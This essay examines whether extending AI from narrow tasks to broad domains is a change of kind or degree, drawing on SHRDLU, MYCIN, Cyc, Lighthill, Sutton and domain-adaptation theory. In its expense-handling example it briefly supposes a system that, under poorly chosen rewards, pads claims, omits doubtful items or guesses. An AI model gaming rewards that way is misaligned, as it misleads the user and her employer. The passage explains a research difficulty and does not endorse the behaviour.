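# Whether widening an AI system from a narrow task to a broad domain changes the research problem

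## What would it mean for widening to change the problem?

Engineers have built most artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do one job, such as playing chess, telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, or flagging suspicious card payments. More recently they have built systems that summarise documents, write computer code and generate images, often with a single underlying model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call these general-purpose AI in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. There are many degrees between single-task and general-purpose systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes a five-level scale by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, on which one level covers a closely related set of tasks, such as board games, and the highest covers every cognitive task humans can do.

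A domain is a set of tasks and conditions with recognisable bounds, such as Go, the streets of one city, or office work. Widening a system means extending it from one domain to a larger one that contains it. Researchers disagree about what that takes. One view is that the gap between narrow and general intelligence is a matter of quantity, and more scale will close it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes this view to nearly the whole of industry and rejects it. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) argues that narrow and general intelligence do not lie on one continuum, and that counting every success in a small domain as progress towards general intelligence commits what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy.

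The dispute is hard to settle in these terms because "more of the same" could mean the same data, the same algorithm or the same goal, and a system can keep one of these while another changes.

### How a system learns

Most current systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Those strengths are the network's parameters, and a training algorithm adjusts them when the network makes mistakes. The network with its trained parameters is the model. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run it.

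A model's training distribution is the range of cases it learned from and how often each kind occurred. A case unlike any of them is out of distribution. *Deep Learning with Python*, a textbook by the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, describes a hypothetical app that names a dish from a photograph. The developers train it on pictures from a social network popular with food enthusiasts, and it scores well over 90% on test pictures. When the public starts using it, it gets eight dishes in ten wrong, because users' snapshots of random plates in random restaurants look nothing like the well-lit, professional pictures it learned from.

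Developers train general-purpose models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns broad patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, before anyone trains it for a particular job. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is further trained to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and outputs that earn reward become more likely. A reward is verifiable if a program can compute it by checking the result, as with a numerical answer or code that must pass a test.

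Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another, and it is positive if it helps and negative if it hurts. Developers spend heavily on pretraining because they expect positive transfer, so that every later task will need less training. As late as 2021, Mitchell described the transfer of learning to new situations as an open problem for machines. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how far pretraining has met developers' expectations since then.

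### Three ways for a domain to grow

A domain can widen by adding tasks of the same type. For example, a program that plays Go can be extended to play chess and shogi. Each game has its own board and rules, but all three have legal moves, an opponent and a final result that is easy to check. The developers can also list all the games before they start.

Widening can also leave the task the same while increasing the range of conditions. Driving to an address without hitting anything is the same task in Phoenix as in Mumbai. The signs, the weather and the habits of other drivers differ, and nobody could list every combination in advance, but people can still say roughly what the car is supposed to do.

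Office work grows in a third way, because nobody can list the tasks themselves. An assistant whose instructions are "sort out the office move" will meet jobs that no one had thought of when its developers trained it, and part of its work is to find out what the job is. Domains like this are open-ended. (The puzzle games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), whose designers never tell the player the objective, are a small artificial case.)

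The edges between these are not clean. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, draw finer lines for agents, meaning systems that act and observe the consequences. They define a task as a goal, a set of constraints, some initial conditions and a verifier that determines success. The environment is the set of rules under which the agent works: which actions exist, how the world responds, what the agent can observe and what feedback it gets. More attempts at the same tasks are then "trajectory scaling", more goals under the same rules are "task scaling", and new rules are "environment scaling". To decide whether two environments E and E′ really differ, they compare the records of observations, actions and feedback that an agent would collect in each:

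d(E, E′) = sup over π of D( P(z | π, E), P(z | π, E′) )

Here z is the record over a fixed number of steps, π is a way of choosing actions, and D measures the distance between two probability distributions. If the distance is zero even under the most revealing π, the agent can't tell the environments apart, however much their code differs.

By this measure, adding more games is a bigger change than it sounds. Chess has different moves and consequences from Go, so it counts as a new environment, whereas a hundred new errands in the same web browser may not. A second city might or might not count. Zhang and colleagues contend that only exposure to many environments will produce agents that cope when the rules change, but theirs is a position paper and they don't test the claim. Their scheme fits open-ended domains least well because it assigns every task a verifier, and they acknowledge that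 for agents that use computers freely, verification usually relies on partial checks or outside procedures.

### The six parts of a research problem

*Deep Learning with Python* treats the model as only one part of a machine learning problem. It tells practitioners to settle the inputs, the targets, the dataset and the measure of success before they start on a model, and it rates framing the problem and gathering clean data as the hardest parts of machine learning.

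A fuller list has six parts. Developers must choose the system's inputs and outputs, collect data, choose a model and a learning method, and pay for the compute. They must also choose an objective, which is the quantity that training pushes up or down, and a test of whether the finished system is any good. The objective and the test are easy to confuse because they are nearly the same in a narrow domain. For example, developers train a chess program to win and judge it by whether it wins.

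Widening an AI system's domain changes the problem in degree if the same approach works at a larger scale, with more examples of the same sort, a bigger network of the same design and more chips. It changes the problem in kind if researchers have to replace part of the method, the objective or the test of success. A rough check is whether the original team could succeed in the broader domain with a hundred times its budget and no new ideas. If it could, the difference is one of degree.

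The distinction between a difference of kind and a difference of degree concerns what sort of work is missing, not how hard that work is. A team might swap one scoring rule for another, a change of kind, in an afternoon. Collecting a thousand times more driving data is a change of degree, but it could take a decade and so much money that few teams could do it.

### A program that reads receipts

Suppose a sales representative eats lunch at the same sandwich chain every working day and wants a program to read the total off each receipt. Once it works, she asks for one that reads receipts from any shop, and then for one that "handles my expenses".

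| Part | One shop's receipts | Any shop's receipts | "Handles my expenses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | A scan in, one number out | The same | Receipts, emails, diary and company policy in; claims and questions out |
| Data | A few hundred receipts with their totals | Many thousands, from many shops | Past claims, which show what she filed and not what she should have filed |
| Model and learning method | A small network that learns from labelled examples | A larger one of the same design | A pretrained general-purpose model, plus software through which it can act |
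| Compute | A laptop | A rented server | Far more, most of it already spent on pretraining |
| Objective | Match the labelled total | The same | Unclear |
| Test of success | Share of totals right on new receipts | The same, on new shops | Unclear |

Going from one shop to any shop mostly takes data. A restaurant bill may show a subtotal, a service charge, a total, the cash handed over and the change, and the program has to pick the right one. A petrol station may put litres where the sandwich chain put pounds. *CUTIE* (2019), which presents a model for extracting information from receipts, names the variety of document layouts as one of the main difficulties. But the answer is still printed on the receipt, and two people who look at the receipt will nearly always agree on it. That is why annotators could label each of the 1,000 scanned receipts in a public collection, described in *Kleister*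 (2021), with its company, date, address and total.

Whether widening changes the problem in kind or only in degree depends on the program one starts with. Suppose the sandwich-shop program didn't learn from examples but followed a fixed rule, "take the number to the right of the word TOTAL on the last line". No number of extra receipts would make that rule work on a hotel bill, so its author would have to replace it with a method that learns. *CUTIE* mentions an earlier system, CloudScan, whose developers made this change to escape fixed invoice templates. For a program that already learns, the same widening can require only more examples. A program may therefore need a new method only once, after which many further widenings are a matter of collecting more examples.

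The request to handle expenses creates a different problem. Both the objective and the test are hard to define, and a million more receipts would not help with either. If training rewards the amount of money her employer pays back, it will favour padded claims. If it rewards claims that go through without a query, it will favour leaving out anything doubtful, including money she is owed. If it penalises bothering her with questions, it will favour guessing. None of these is what she meant, and she may not be able to say what she did mean until she sees a claim she dislikes. The test is hard to define because two accountants could disagree about how much of a dinner with a client who is also an old friend counts as business, and an auditor could overrule both of them a year later.

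Her employer could help by publishing a strict policy that covers only rail fares and hotels, up to a fixed sum, and requires receipts. A program can check claims against that policy. This is sensible, and a good deal of practical engineering probably consists of it, but it works by making the domain narrow again.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on a competition in abstract puzzles, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) state the contrast more generally. They write that current reasoning models can reliably automate a task domain, "with no new science needed", if the pretraining data cover the knowledge that the tasks require and the tasks provide a verifiable feedback signal. Reading totals meets both conditions. Handling expenses probably meets the knowledge condition, since the web is full of tax guidance, but fails the feedback condition. This is an assessment by people who run benchmarks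 (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and no experiment supports it in that form. They also present the conditions only as sufficient, so a domain that lacks one may or may not need new science.

### Chollet's levels of generalisation

Counting tasks is a poor way to measure breadth. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) instead grades systems by how far the situations they can handle may differ from those they have already met. At the lowest level, a noughts-and-crosses program that runs through every possible position does not generalise, because it cannot meet a new one. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution, such as new photographs of cats and dogs, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after training on a dense sample of examples. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks and environments without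 further human help, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. The paper's examples are a car that can drive anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a strange kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet credited it to humans and possibly some other species.

On this scale the any-shop receipt reader is still local, provided its developers have sampled enough shops. A system that plays fifty games may be local too, if it trained on all fifty. Chollet states that adding tasks to a test does not make it a different kind of test while developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for them. In 2019 he doubted that any AI system had reached the broad level. In the current edition of *Deep Learning with Python*, he writes that the field is moving towards it, and he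 dates a major shift to 2024, when methods that let a system search or adjust itself while it works on a problem became prominent.

The scale also depends on whether a situation is new only to the system or to its developers as well. Chollet uses "system-centric generalisation" for handling cases that the system has not met. Developer-aware generalisation is stricter and requires that the developers have not met them either. Suppose an engineer studies one type of IQ-test question, works out the trick and writes it as code. The program can now answer questions of that type that it has never processed, so it generalises in the system-centric sense. But the engineer did all the thinking, and Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

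Training data can replace an engineer's knowledge of a task. His example is a table that stores situations together with good actions, matches any new situation to the nearest stored one, and returns the action found there. The table generalises only slightly and never gets better at it. Yet for any task with unlimited training data, such as a video game, a big enough table could reach any level of skill. He says the developers have "bought" the skill. He doesn't object to this when the skill is all that anyone wants, and the sales representative with her sandwich receipts has no reason to care how the program gets its answers. But to use the score as evidence about the next domain, people would have to subtract whatever the developers supplied, as knowledge or as examples. With a model pretrained on much of the web, hardly anyone can say exactly what that was. The subtraction is far easier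 for a program made of hand-written rules.

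## Why did the small-domain programs of the 1960s to 1980s not extend?

From the 1960s to the 1980s, AI researchers mostly wrote their programs' knowledge by hand, as rules, definitions and procedures. Anyone who reads the code can see what knowledge the developers supplied and where it ends. Some of these programs did remarkably well in small domains, and many researchers expected the same approach to work in larger ones. It didn't, for reasons that differ from program to program.

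### SHRDLU and the microworld strategy

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made small domains a deliberate strategy around 1970. They called each one a microworld and compared it to a fairyland. It was a model of some piece of reality, so simplified that nearly everything true in it would be false outside. Like physicists who start with frictionless planes, they bet that the simple case contained the principles and that the complications could come later.

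The most famous microworld was a table top with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. Between 1968 and 1970 Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that carried out typed English commands and answered questions about this table. The table was simulated, and the computer drew it on a screen with an arm that moved the blocks.

Wilks's *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm* (1974), a survey from Stanford, explains how SHRDLU processes a command such as "pick up the big red block". SHRDLU's grammar consists of small procedures, so the program reads a sentence by running one that looks for a noun phrase and another that looks for a verb phrase. While parsing, it can consult its facts about the table and the simple labels that words carry, such as "physical object" or "animate". The verb is also a procedure. To pick something up, the program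 must achieve the goals of grasping it and then raising the hand, and then record the event.

That record makes the famous dialogue possible. The user asks when the program picked up a green pyramid, and it replies that it did so while stacking up some blocks. When the user asks why, it answers "to get rid of it". Earlier AI programs had accepted only short sentences of a fixed form, and linguists' grammars made no use of inference or of facts about the world. SHRDLU, which had a vocabulary of about 175 words, combined a grammar with inference and facts about its world.

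MIT planned to widen SHRDLU. The laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, addressed to the US defence research agency, lists electronics as a new domain for the language programs in place of blocks. But by December 1974 Wilks was reporting that Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU and begun a new system on "entirely different principles". In a 1973 lecture, Winograd had already placed SHRDLU in a "first generation" of language systems and described a second generation by other people.

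Wilks found this strange, because nobody had criticised SHRDLU in print or shown that it was fundamentally wrong. He attributed it partly to fashion, repeating an American professor's remark that AI has an affair with somebody's work every year or two and then falls out of love for no better reason than it fell in. He then criticised SHRDLU himself.

His main complaint was that SHRDLU's word meanings were tied to the table. "Block" can also mean an obstruction or a mental inhibition, and he doubted that the program's labels could express the difference, let alone be used to choose the right sense. "Pick up" was a worse case, because its definition is a set of instructions for moving the arm, which is no help in understanding "I picked up my bags from the platform and ran for the train". A programmer could write separate procedures for picking up luggage, a child from school and a bit of Portuguese,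 but the list has no obvious end, and writing one procedure doesn't make the next any easier to write.

Wilks also pointed out that the table top is logically closed, meaning that whatever happens there follows from the rules without exception. Ordinary language often depends on looser inferences. In "the soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall", readers take "several" to mean the women, relying on the generalisation that people who are shot tend to fall, which has many exceptions. SHRDLU worked by proving things, so adding more facts about blocks would not have enabled it to draw conclusions that were only likely. Unlike the objection about "block", this one concerns a part of the method that researchers would have had to replace.

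But Wilks conceded that nobody had shown that the missing abilities could not be added, and that Winograd had not tried to extend the program "in any straightforward sense". SHRDLU is weaker evidence about widening than its reputation suggests, because researchers abandoned it before they had seriously tested how far it could be extended.

Winograd's later account weakens the evidence further. Winograd (1991), in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, recalled that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line. A question close to one in the dialogue would probably have got an answer, but nobody tried to make the program usable by a stranger who wanted to move blocks. He said the pressure was to produce something one could demonstrate. SHRDLU therefore did not fully cover even its small domain. Winograd also came to doubt the idea of conversing with such a machine. The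 essay *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias* quotes him as saying that successful communication "depends on the real intelligence on the part of the listener", which the computer did not have.

### The combinatorial explosion

The British Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who did not work in AI, whether the field deserved its funding. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointments he found. A program with a large store of knowledge has to consider ways of grouping the items in it, and the number of possible groupings grows far faster than the number of items.

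A small calculation gives the flavour. Suppose a program describes any situation by ten features, each of which can take five values. The number of different situations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

or about 9.8 million. A computer that checks a million situations a second gets through them in ten seconds. An eleventh feature multiplies the number by five, and the job takes 49 seconds. With twenty features there are about 95 trillion situations, and the same computer needs three years.

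Faster computers do little to widen a program that works through every combination. A computer a hundred times as fast cannot handle even three extra features, because three multiply the work by 125. Widening such a program therefore fails the rough check of whether the original team could do it with a hundred times its budget and no new ideas, since the team could add only two features before getting stuck again.

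Lighthill applied the general argument to SHRDLU, which he admired. He wrote that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were just enough for a slow conversation about the table top. The table top was limited enough for theorem proving to resolve the ambiguities in the user's English, but he argued that any extension to a much wider range of subjects "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

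The calculation applies only to programs that go through the combinations, and Lighthill knew that the successful ones relied instead on what people already knew about the domain. Dendral inferred the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometer readings, and it did well because its developers had studied in great detail how the readings relate to the structure. Chess programs played like decent club players by using a formula that human players had worked out for judging positions. But knowledge of mass spectra is no use in chess, so each program was confined to the domain its developers had studied. Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program, which would still run into the explosion, was as remote as ever.

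John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. He regretted that a few people had been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. He thought the serious difficulty was representation, which means finding a form in which a program can hold knowledge about the world and use it. Until researchers made progress on that, he thought, they had little hope of getting programs to acquire knowledge for themselves.

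The ten-feature example shows how the two difficulties are connected. If only three of the ten features matter, the program has just 125 cases to consider. In a narrow domain, the developer can choose those three features once. In a wide domain, the features that matter for a burst pipe differ from those that matter for a job interview, so the program has to work out which ones apply each time. The heuristic avoids the combinatorial explosion, but somebody must then work out how to represent which features are relevant to which situations.

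McCarthy's best example is one he took from Lighthill, an automatic landing system for aircraft. Lighthill had praised the system, which used ordinary control engineering and outperformed human pilots, as the kind of success AI had failed to match. McCarthy agreed that nobody should use AI methods for it. The system had radio signals that gave the aircraft's exact position, and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear. He then imagined landing on an unprepared dirt strip with no radio, where the machine would have to find the strip by sight, tell it apart from a road, and watch for cows, potholes and mud. The task is still to land an aircraft, but the engineers who built the first system had no method for doing any of this, and more precise radio signals would not have given them one.

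Lighthill and McCarthy were closer on whether widening the domain was a change of degree or kind than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both thought that existing general programs would not come to handle a wide domain just by getting bigger. Lighthill saw this as a reason to fund specialised applications, while McCarthy thought it described the research that remained to be done.

### MYCIN and the cholera patient

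Expert systems were deliberately narrow, each holding the knowledge of specialists in a single field. Stanford researchers developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. McCarthy (1984) used it as his main example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, a lecture about what such programs lacked. He called expert systems brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limits.

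MYCIN prompts the physician for the patient's name, sex and age, then for suspected organisms, likely sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results. The physician types single words or stock phrases. The program's knowledge consists of rules, each with a pattern and an action that it carries out when the facts collected so far match the pattern. It then recommends a course of antibiotics and can explain how it reached the recommendation. In tests it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists who worked in the same way.

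MYCIN's limits come from what its rules can refer to. The rules have terms for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites, antibiotics and treatments, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. MYCIN represents even patients only partly, since it gathers facts about one at a time and cannot compare two. Modifying it to learn from its own cases would therefore be difficult.

MYCIN also makes no prognosis and no plans. McCarthy's *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), a later part of the same lecture, explains why it could manage without them. Its rules can go straight from findings to treatment because the doctors who supplied them had already considered what each treatment does to a patient. McCarthy imagines an antibiotic that works only if the patient has no fever. MYCIN would then have to plan how to bring the fever down, check that it had gone, and only then give the drug. As far as he knew,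 treating these infections required nothing of the sort, though he allowed that he might think otherwise if he knew more about bacterial diseases. The narrow domain had removed the need for planning, which wider medicine plainly uses.

The omission shows when a user enters into MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommends only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss from diarrhoea long before finishing the course. A physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

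A rule to replace fluids in cholera cases would be easy to add, but it would fix only this example. Someone would still have to foresee every other case in which the patient can die while the treatment is working. MYCIN has no way to represent two simultaneous processes, here the antibiotic killing bacteria and the gut losing water, and compare their speeds. McCarthy knew of no formal system at the time that handled simultaneous events conveniently, and he called this a major unsolved problem.

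He also doubted that rules of MYCIN's type could hold common-sense knowledge at all. Everyone knows that two objects often make a noise when they collide. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain one, or to work out why the dog didn't bark when someone crossed the gravel. A rule in an expert system stores a fact only as a step in a particular procedure, so each of these uses would need its own rule.

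The method did transfer to other narrow domains. MYCIN's developers separated its general machinery from its medical content, and other researchers used that machinery to build PUFF, a program that interpreted lung function tests. Specialists had to supply a new set of rules, and the result was a second narrow program that nobody could combine with MYCIN to match a physician's breadth of knowledge.

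MYCIN's lack of common sense did not make it a bad program. In the discussion after his lecture, printed in *Common Sense Reasoning* (1984), McCarthy said that the physician was supposed to provide the common sense, and that it was not clear whether the program needed any for its intended job. He added that many useful programs, including chess programs, have none.

In the same discussion, a questioner asked whether a program would need something like twenty years of experience to acquire a decent amount of common sense, or whether researchers could speed that up. McCarthy answered with a program for playing draughts (checkers) that Arthur Samuel had written in the 1950s, which learned from experience by adjusting numerical parameters. The trouble was that some of the behaviour one wanted from it did not correspond to any setting of the parameters. In a much simplified version, the program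 might rate a position by

score = w₁ × (lead in pieces) + w₂ × (lead in kings) + w₃ × (freedom to move)

and learn the three weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ by playing. Suppose good play means sacrificing pieces in one recognisable kind of position and hoarding them in every other. If none of the three quantities picks out that kind of position, no value of w₁ will produce both behaviours, and a million more games will not help. Somebody has to give the program a way to represent the situation first. This is as clean a case of a difference in kind as the period offers, and it concerns a program that learns, so hand-written rules were not the only obstacle.

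### Cyc and the breadth hypothesis

Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, both prominent in expert-systems research, agreed that the programs were brittle but thought they needed vastly more knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, first presented in 1987, they proposed the breadth hypothesis, which holds that to handle an unexpected situation, a system must often fall back on increasingly general knowledge or draw an analogy with specific knowledge from a distant field. On this view, expert systems failed outside their specialities because they lacked both kinds of knowledge.

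If the hypothesis is right, a program needs no special rule for the cholera patient. It could infer that the patient's lost fluid must be replaced from the facts that a leaking tank runs dry unless someone refills it and that a body is similar to a tank in this respect.

Lenat had started to build such a program in 1984, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He called it Cyc, after "encyclopedia". Most of the knowledge it needed, though, was what encyclopedias leave out because every reader already has it, such as that people who die stay dead, that nobody can be in two cities at once, and that a glass of water should be carried the right way up. Cyc's staff wrote these facts by hand in a formal logical language. Some of the facts contradicted each other, so the staff divided them into contexts. Cyc could then contain both the statement that vampires do not exist and the statement that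 Dracula is a vampire. The plan was to type in knowledge until Cyc had enough to understand ordinary text and could learn mainly by reading. Lenat expected this to happen in the 1990s.

Cyc was in effect a bet that broad domains differed from narrow ones only in degree. It kept the hand-written knowledge and logical inference of the earlier programs and increased the amount of knowledge by several orders of magnitude. Lenat worked on it until his death in 2023. Yuxi Liu (2025), in the essay *Cyc*, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and 200 million dollars.

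The company that took over the Cyc project found paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used Cyc to help researchers query its patient records. But the switch to learning by reading never happened on anything like the planned scale, and people went on entering knowledge by hand. Cyc also ran into Lighthill's problem, because a general theorem prover has more ways to combine assertions as their number grows. The engineers ended up writing over a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules to get answers in a reasonable time.

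Cyc's failure to take off is hard to interpret. The breadth hypothesis concerns what a system needs to know, and it could be true even if typing that knowledge in is hopeless. Nor did anyone have a firm basis for saying how much knowledge would be enough, so a defender could always say that Cyc needed a few million more assertions. A better test would have been to measure how much work each new subject took to enter. If general knowledge supports specific knowledge, the fiftieth subject should take much less work than the fifth. But most of Cyc was proprietary, and outsiders never got the figures needed to check this.

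Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that such a project could not work at any size, because much of what people know about everyday life is skill rather than facts. Someone who knows how far to stand from a stranger in a lift has probably never held a belief about the distance. On his view, Cyc's staff in Austin were writing down the wrong sort of thing, and the project's history is at least consistent with this view.

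### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus also popularised the most general argument against reading small successes as progress. He took the phrase "first-step fallacy" from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation in the 1950s and lost faith in it. In a paper of 1960, Bar-Hillel considered a story about a boy who is looking for his toy box and finds it, and which contains the sentence "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that the pen is a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that a program could not get such sentences right without a universal encyclopedia, and he thought the idea of giving it one too fanciful to discuss. (Lenat began typing 24 years later.)

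Bar-Hillel thought that the first step, from a machine that can't do something to one that does it badly, is usually much shorter than the step from doing it badly to doing it well. People assume instead that once a machine can do something badly, the hard part is over and further work will make it do the thing well. Dreyfus extended this argument to AI as a whole. He attacked the belief that researchers had been moving along a continuum towards intelligence, so that any improvement counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

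Mitchell updated the argument in 2021, pointing out that people had greeted the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 each as a step towards general intelligence. She agreed with Dreyfus that the unexpected obstacle is common sense. She also argued that observers misjudge how much progress remains because they assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines. A program that beats a grandmaster therefore seems close to general intelligence, when the things a small child does easily may be much further off.

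This is a correct criticism of one inference. SHRDLU's dialogue was no evidence that the same methods would handle a railway platform, and MYCIN's scores were no evidence that it could look after a patient. But refuting an argument for a continuous path does not show that there is a gap. The joke about the monkey works because everyone knows roughly how tall trees are and how far away the moon is. Nobody had comparable measurements for AI in 1972, and Mitchell did not have them in 2021.

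Early failure, like early success, does not settle whether work on narrow tasks can lead to a broad system. Lighthill was right about the methods he had seen but much less reliable about which tasks were possible. He wrote that the recognition of handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on millions of cheques a day. Sentences like the one about the soldiers and the women became the basis of a standard test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, on which models with broad pretraining passed 90% around 2019. Lighthill also reported a general view that nobody should expect a highly general learning system with a large knowledge base before the end of the 20th century, and none had been built by then.

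A failure is more informative when there is a reason why a larger version would fail too. The number of cases grows as 5ⁿ for any program that enumerates them, the draughts program's weights cannot express the desired behaviour, and a theorem prover cannot handle a sentence that depends on what usually happens. Each of these identifies a part of the method that has to be dropped. Cyc struggled for a long time, spent a great deal of money and missed a date, but there is no comparable demonstration that a larger version would fail. Its record justifies some pessimism about hand-written knowledge, but it is weaker evidence than the other cases provide.

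### Sutton's reply

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, drew the opposite lesson from the same decades. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods that can use ever more computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. He says that building researchers' knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress levels off and someone eventually overtakes them with search or learning on a much larger scale. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because the researchers who were overtaken were often those who understood the subject best.

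Sutton's essay supports the main point of the history above, although people often cite it to argue that widening requires only scale. Each of its examples centres on a difference of kind, by the definition used here. Modern speech recognition, for instance, came from statistical methods that learned from recordings, not from giving the hand-built systems of the 1970s more rules and a faster computer.

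Once a field has moved to search and learning, he expects further progress to be a matter of degree, coming mostly from more computation, and he warns researchers against building their own knowledge back into their systems. The receipt reader developed in the same way on a small scale. Its author had to give up the fixed rule once, and after that more receipts were enough.

This also explains why Lighthill and Sutton reached opposite conclusions about computing power. Lighthill was thinking of programs that use it to go through combinations, where a hundredfold increase allows only two or three more features. A system that learns uses it to find out which combinations it can ignore. Computing power became much more useful once researchers had invented methods that learn.

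It is less certain whether one replacement is enough. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and is one of Sutton's main examples, searched about 200 million positions a second, but it judged them with a formula that its engineers had built and tuned with the help of grandmasters. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in a reply, *A Better Lesson* (2019), that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, only in different places. Image-recognition networks, for instance, work well partly because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton accepts a few such built-in assumptions but wants to keep them to a minimum, so he and Brooks disagree about how many more of them wider domains will need.

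His examples are also limited as evidence about widening. Chess, Go, speech transcription and image labelling are each a single task, and researchers had an agreed way to score each one before the general methods arrived. Computation raised the scores on those existing measures, but it did not have to supply a missing objective or test of success in any of the four cases.

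## What does learning theory say about moving to a wider domain?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a program can learn from examples. It separates errors that more data can reduce from those it can't. It can't determine how many built-in assumptions a wider domain will need, which is what Sutton and Brooks disagree about.

### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, analysed a rule that sorts inputs into two groups, such as spam and not spam. The rule learns from plentiful labelled examples in an old domain, say the email of existing users, and then has to work in a new one, the email of somebody who has just signed up. Leaving out a term for the limited size of the samples, their result is

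ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the trained rule, S is the old domain and T is the new one. The terms ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of cases that h gets wrong in S and in T.

The middle term, ½ d(S, T), is the gap between the domains. Two rules that the learning method could have produced may disagree more often in one domain than in the other. The gap is the largest difference between the two rates of disagreement, over all pairs of such rules. Measuring it requires only example inputs, without the right answers. In practice, engineers approximate it by training a classifier to tell which domain an input came from. If the classifier does hardly better than chance, the gap is probably small.

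The last term, λ, is the joint error. Each rule the method could produce has an error in the old domain and an error in the new one, and λ is the smallest sum of the two that any single rule achieves.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there exceeds their rate in the old domain by at most the gap. In the old domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So the error of h in the new domain is at most the sum of its error in the old domain, the gap, and the errors of h* in both domains.

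Suppose the sales representative's program has to decide whether a receipt is for a meal. It learned from big chains' receipts and now has to handle receipts from independent shops. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | Error in old domain | Gap | Joint error λ | Bound on error in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on chains only | 3% | 12% | 2% | 17% |
| Trained on chains, hotels, market stalls and cafés | 4% | 5% | 3% | 12% |
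| Trained at one firm, used at another with different rules | 2% | 0% | 30% | 32% |

Training on more varied receipts makes the old domain slightly harder, but it brings the training data closer to what independent shops print, and the bound falls from 17% to 12%. Ben-David and colleagues prove a version of the bound for several old domains, using the gap between the new domain and a weighted mixture of the old ones. The mixture can resemble the new domain more closely than any single old domain does.

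In the last row, the program instead decides whether the employer will pay for a meal. One firm pays for wine with dinner and the other doesn't. Their staff eat in the same restaurants, so the receipts look alike and the gap is zero. At each firm, 30% of the receipts include wine. A program that sees only the receipt must give the same answer at both firms, so it gets every receipt with wine wrong at one firm or the other. No rule based on the receipt alone can bring the joint error below 30%, however many receipts the developers collect. To lower it, they have to add the firm's policy to the program's inputs.

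That change creates a new problem. If all the training examples come from one firm, the policy is the same in every example and the program can't learn what difference it makes. In terms of the bound, the joint error falls but the gap rises sharply, because two rules that agree everywhere under the old policy can disagree everywhere under the new one. The change was one of kind, but it makes the rest of the work a matter of degree, since the developers now need examples from many firms.

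A large joint error can sometimes be reduced without changing the kind of method. The error depends on which rules the method can produce, and a bigger network of the same design can produce more of them. If the program was only too small to represent a rule that works for both domains, making it bigger is enough. But in the simplified draughts program, no setting of the three weights gave the desired play, so somebody had to supply a new quantity for it to weigh.

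### An upper bound, not a prediction

The bound gives a ceiling on the error, and the real error may be far lower. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on a program that sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative. The new domain was clothing, and the old domains included books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well over one half, which is useless as a guarantee because a coin toss would be wrong only half the time. They say their curves are not numerical substitutes for the true error, but the curves had the right shape, and training on more distant products led to more mistakes.

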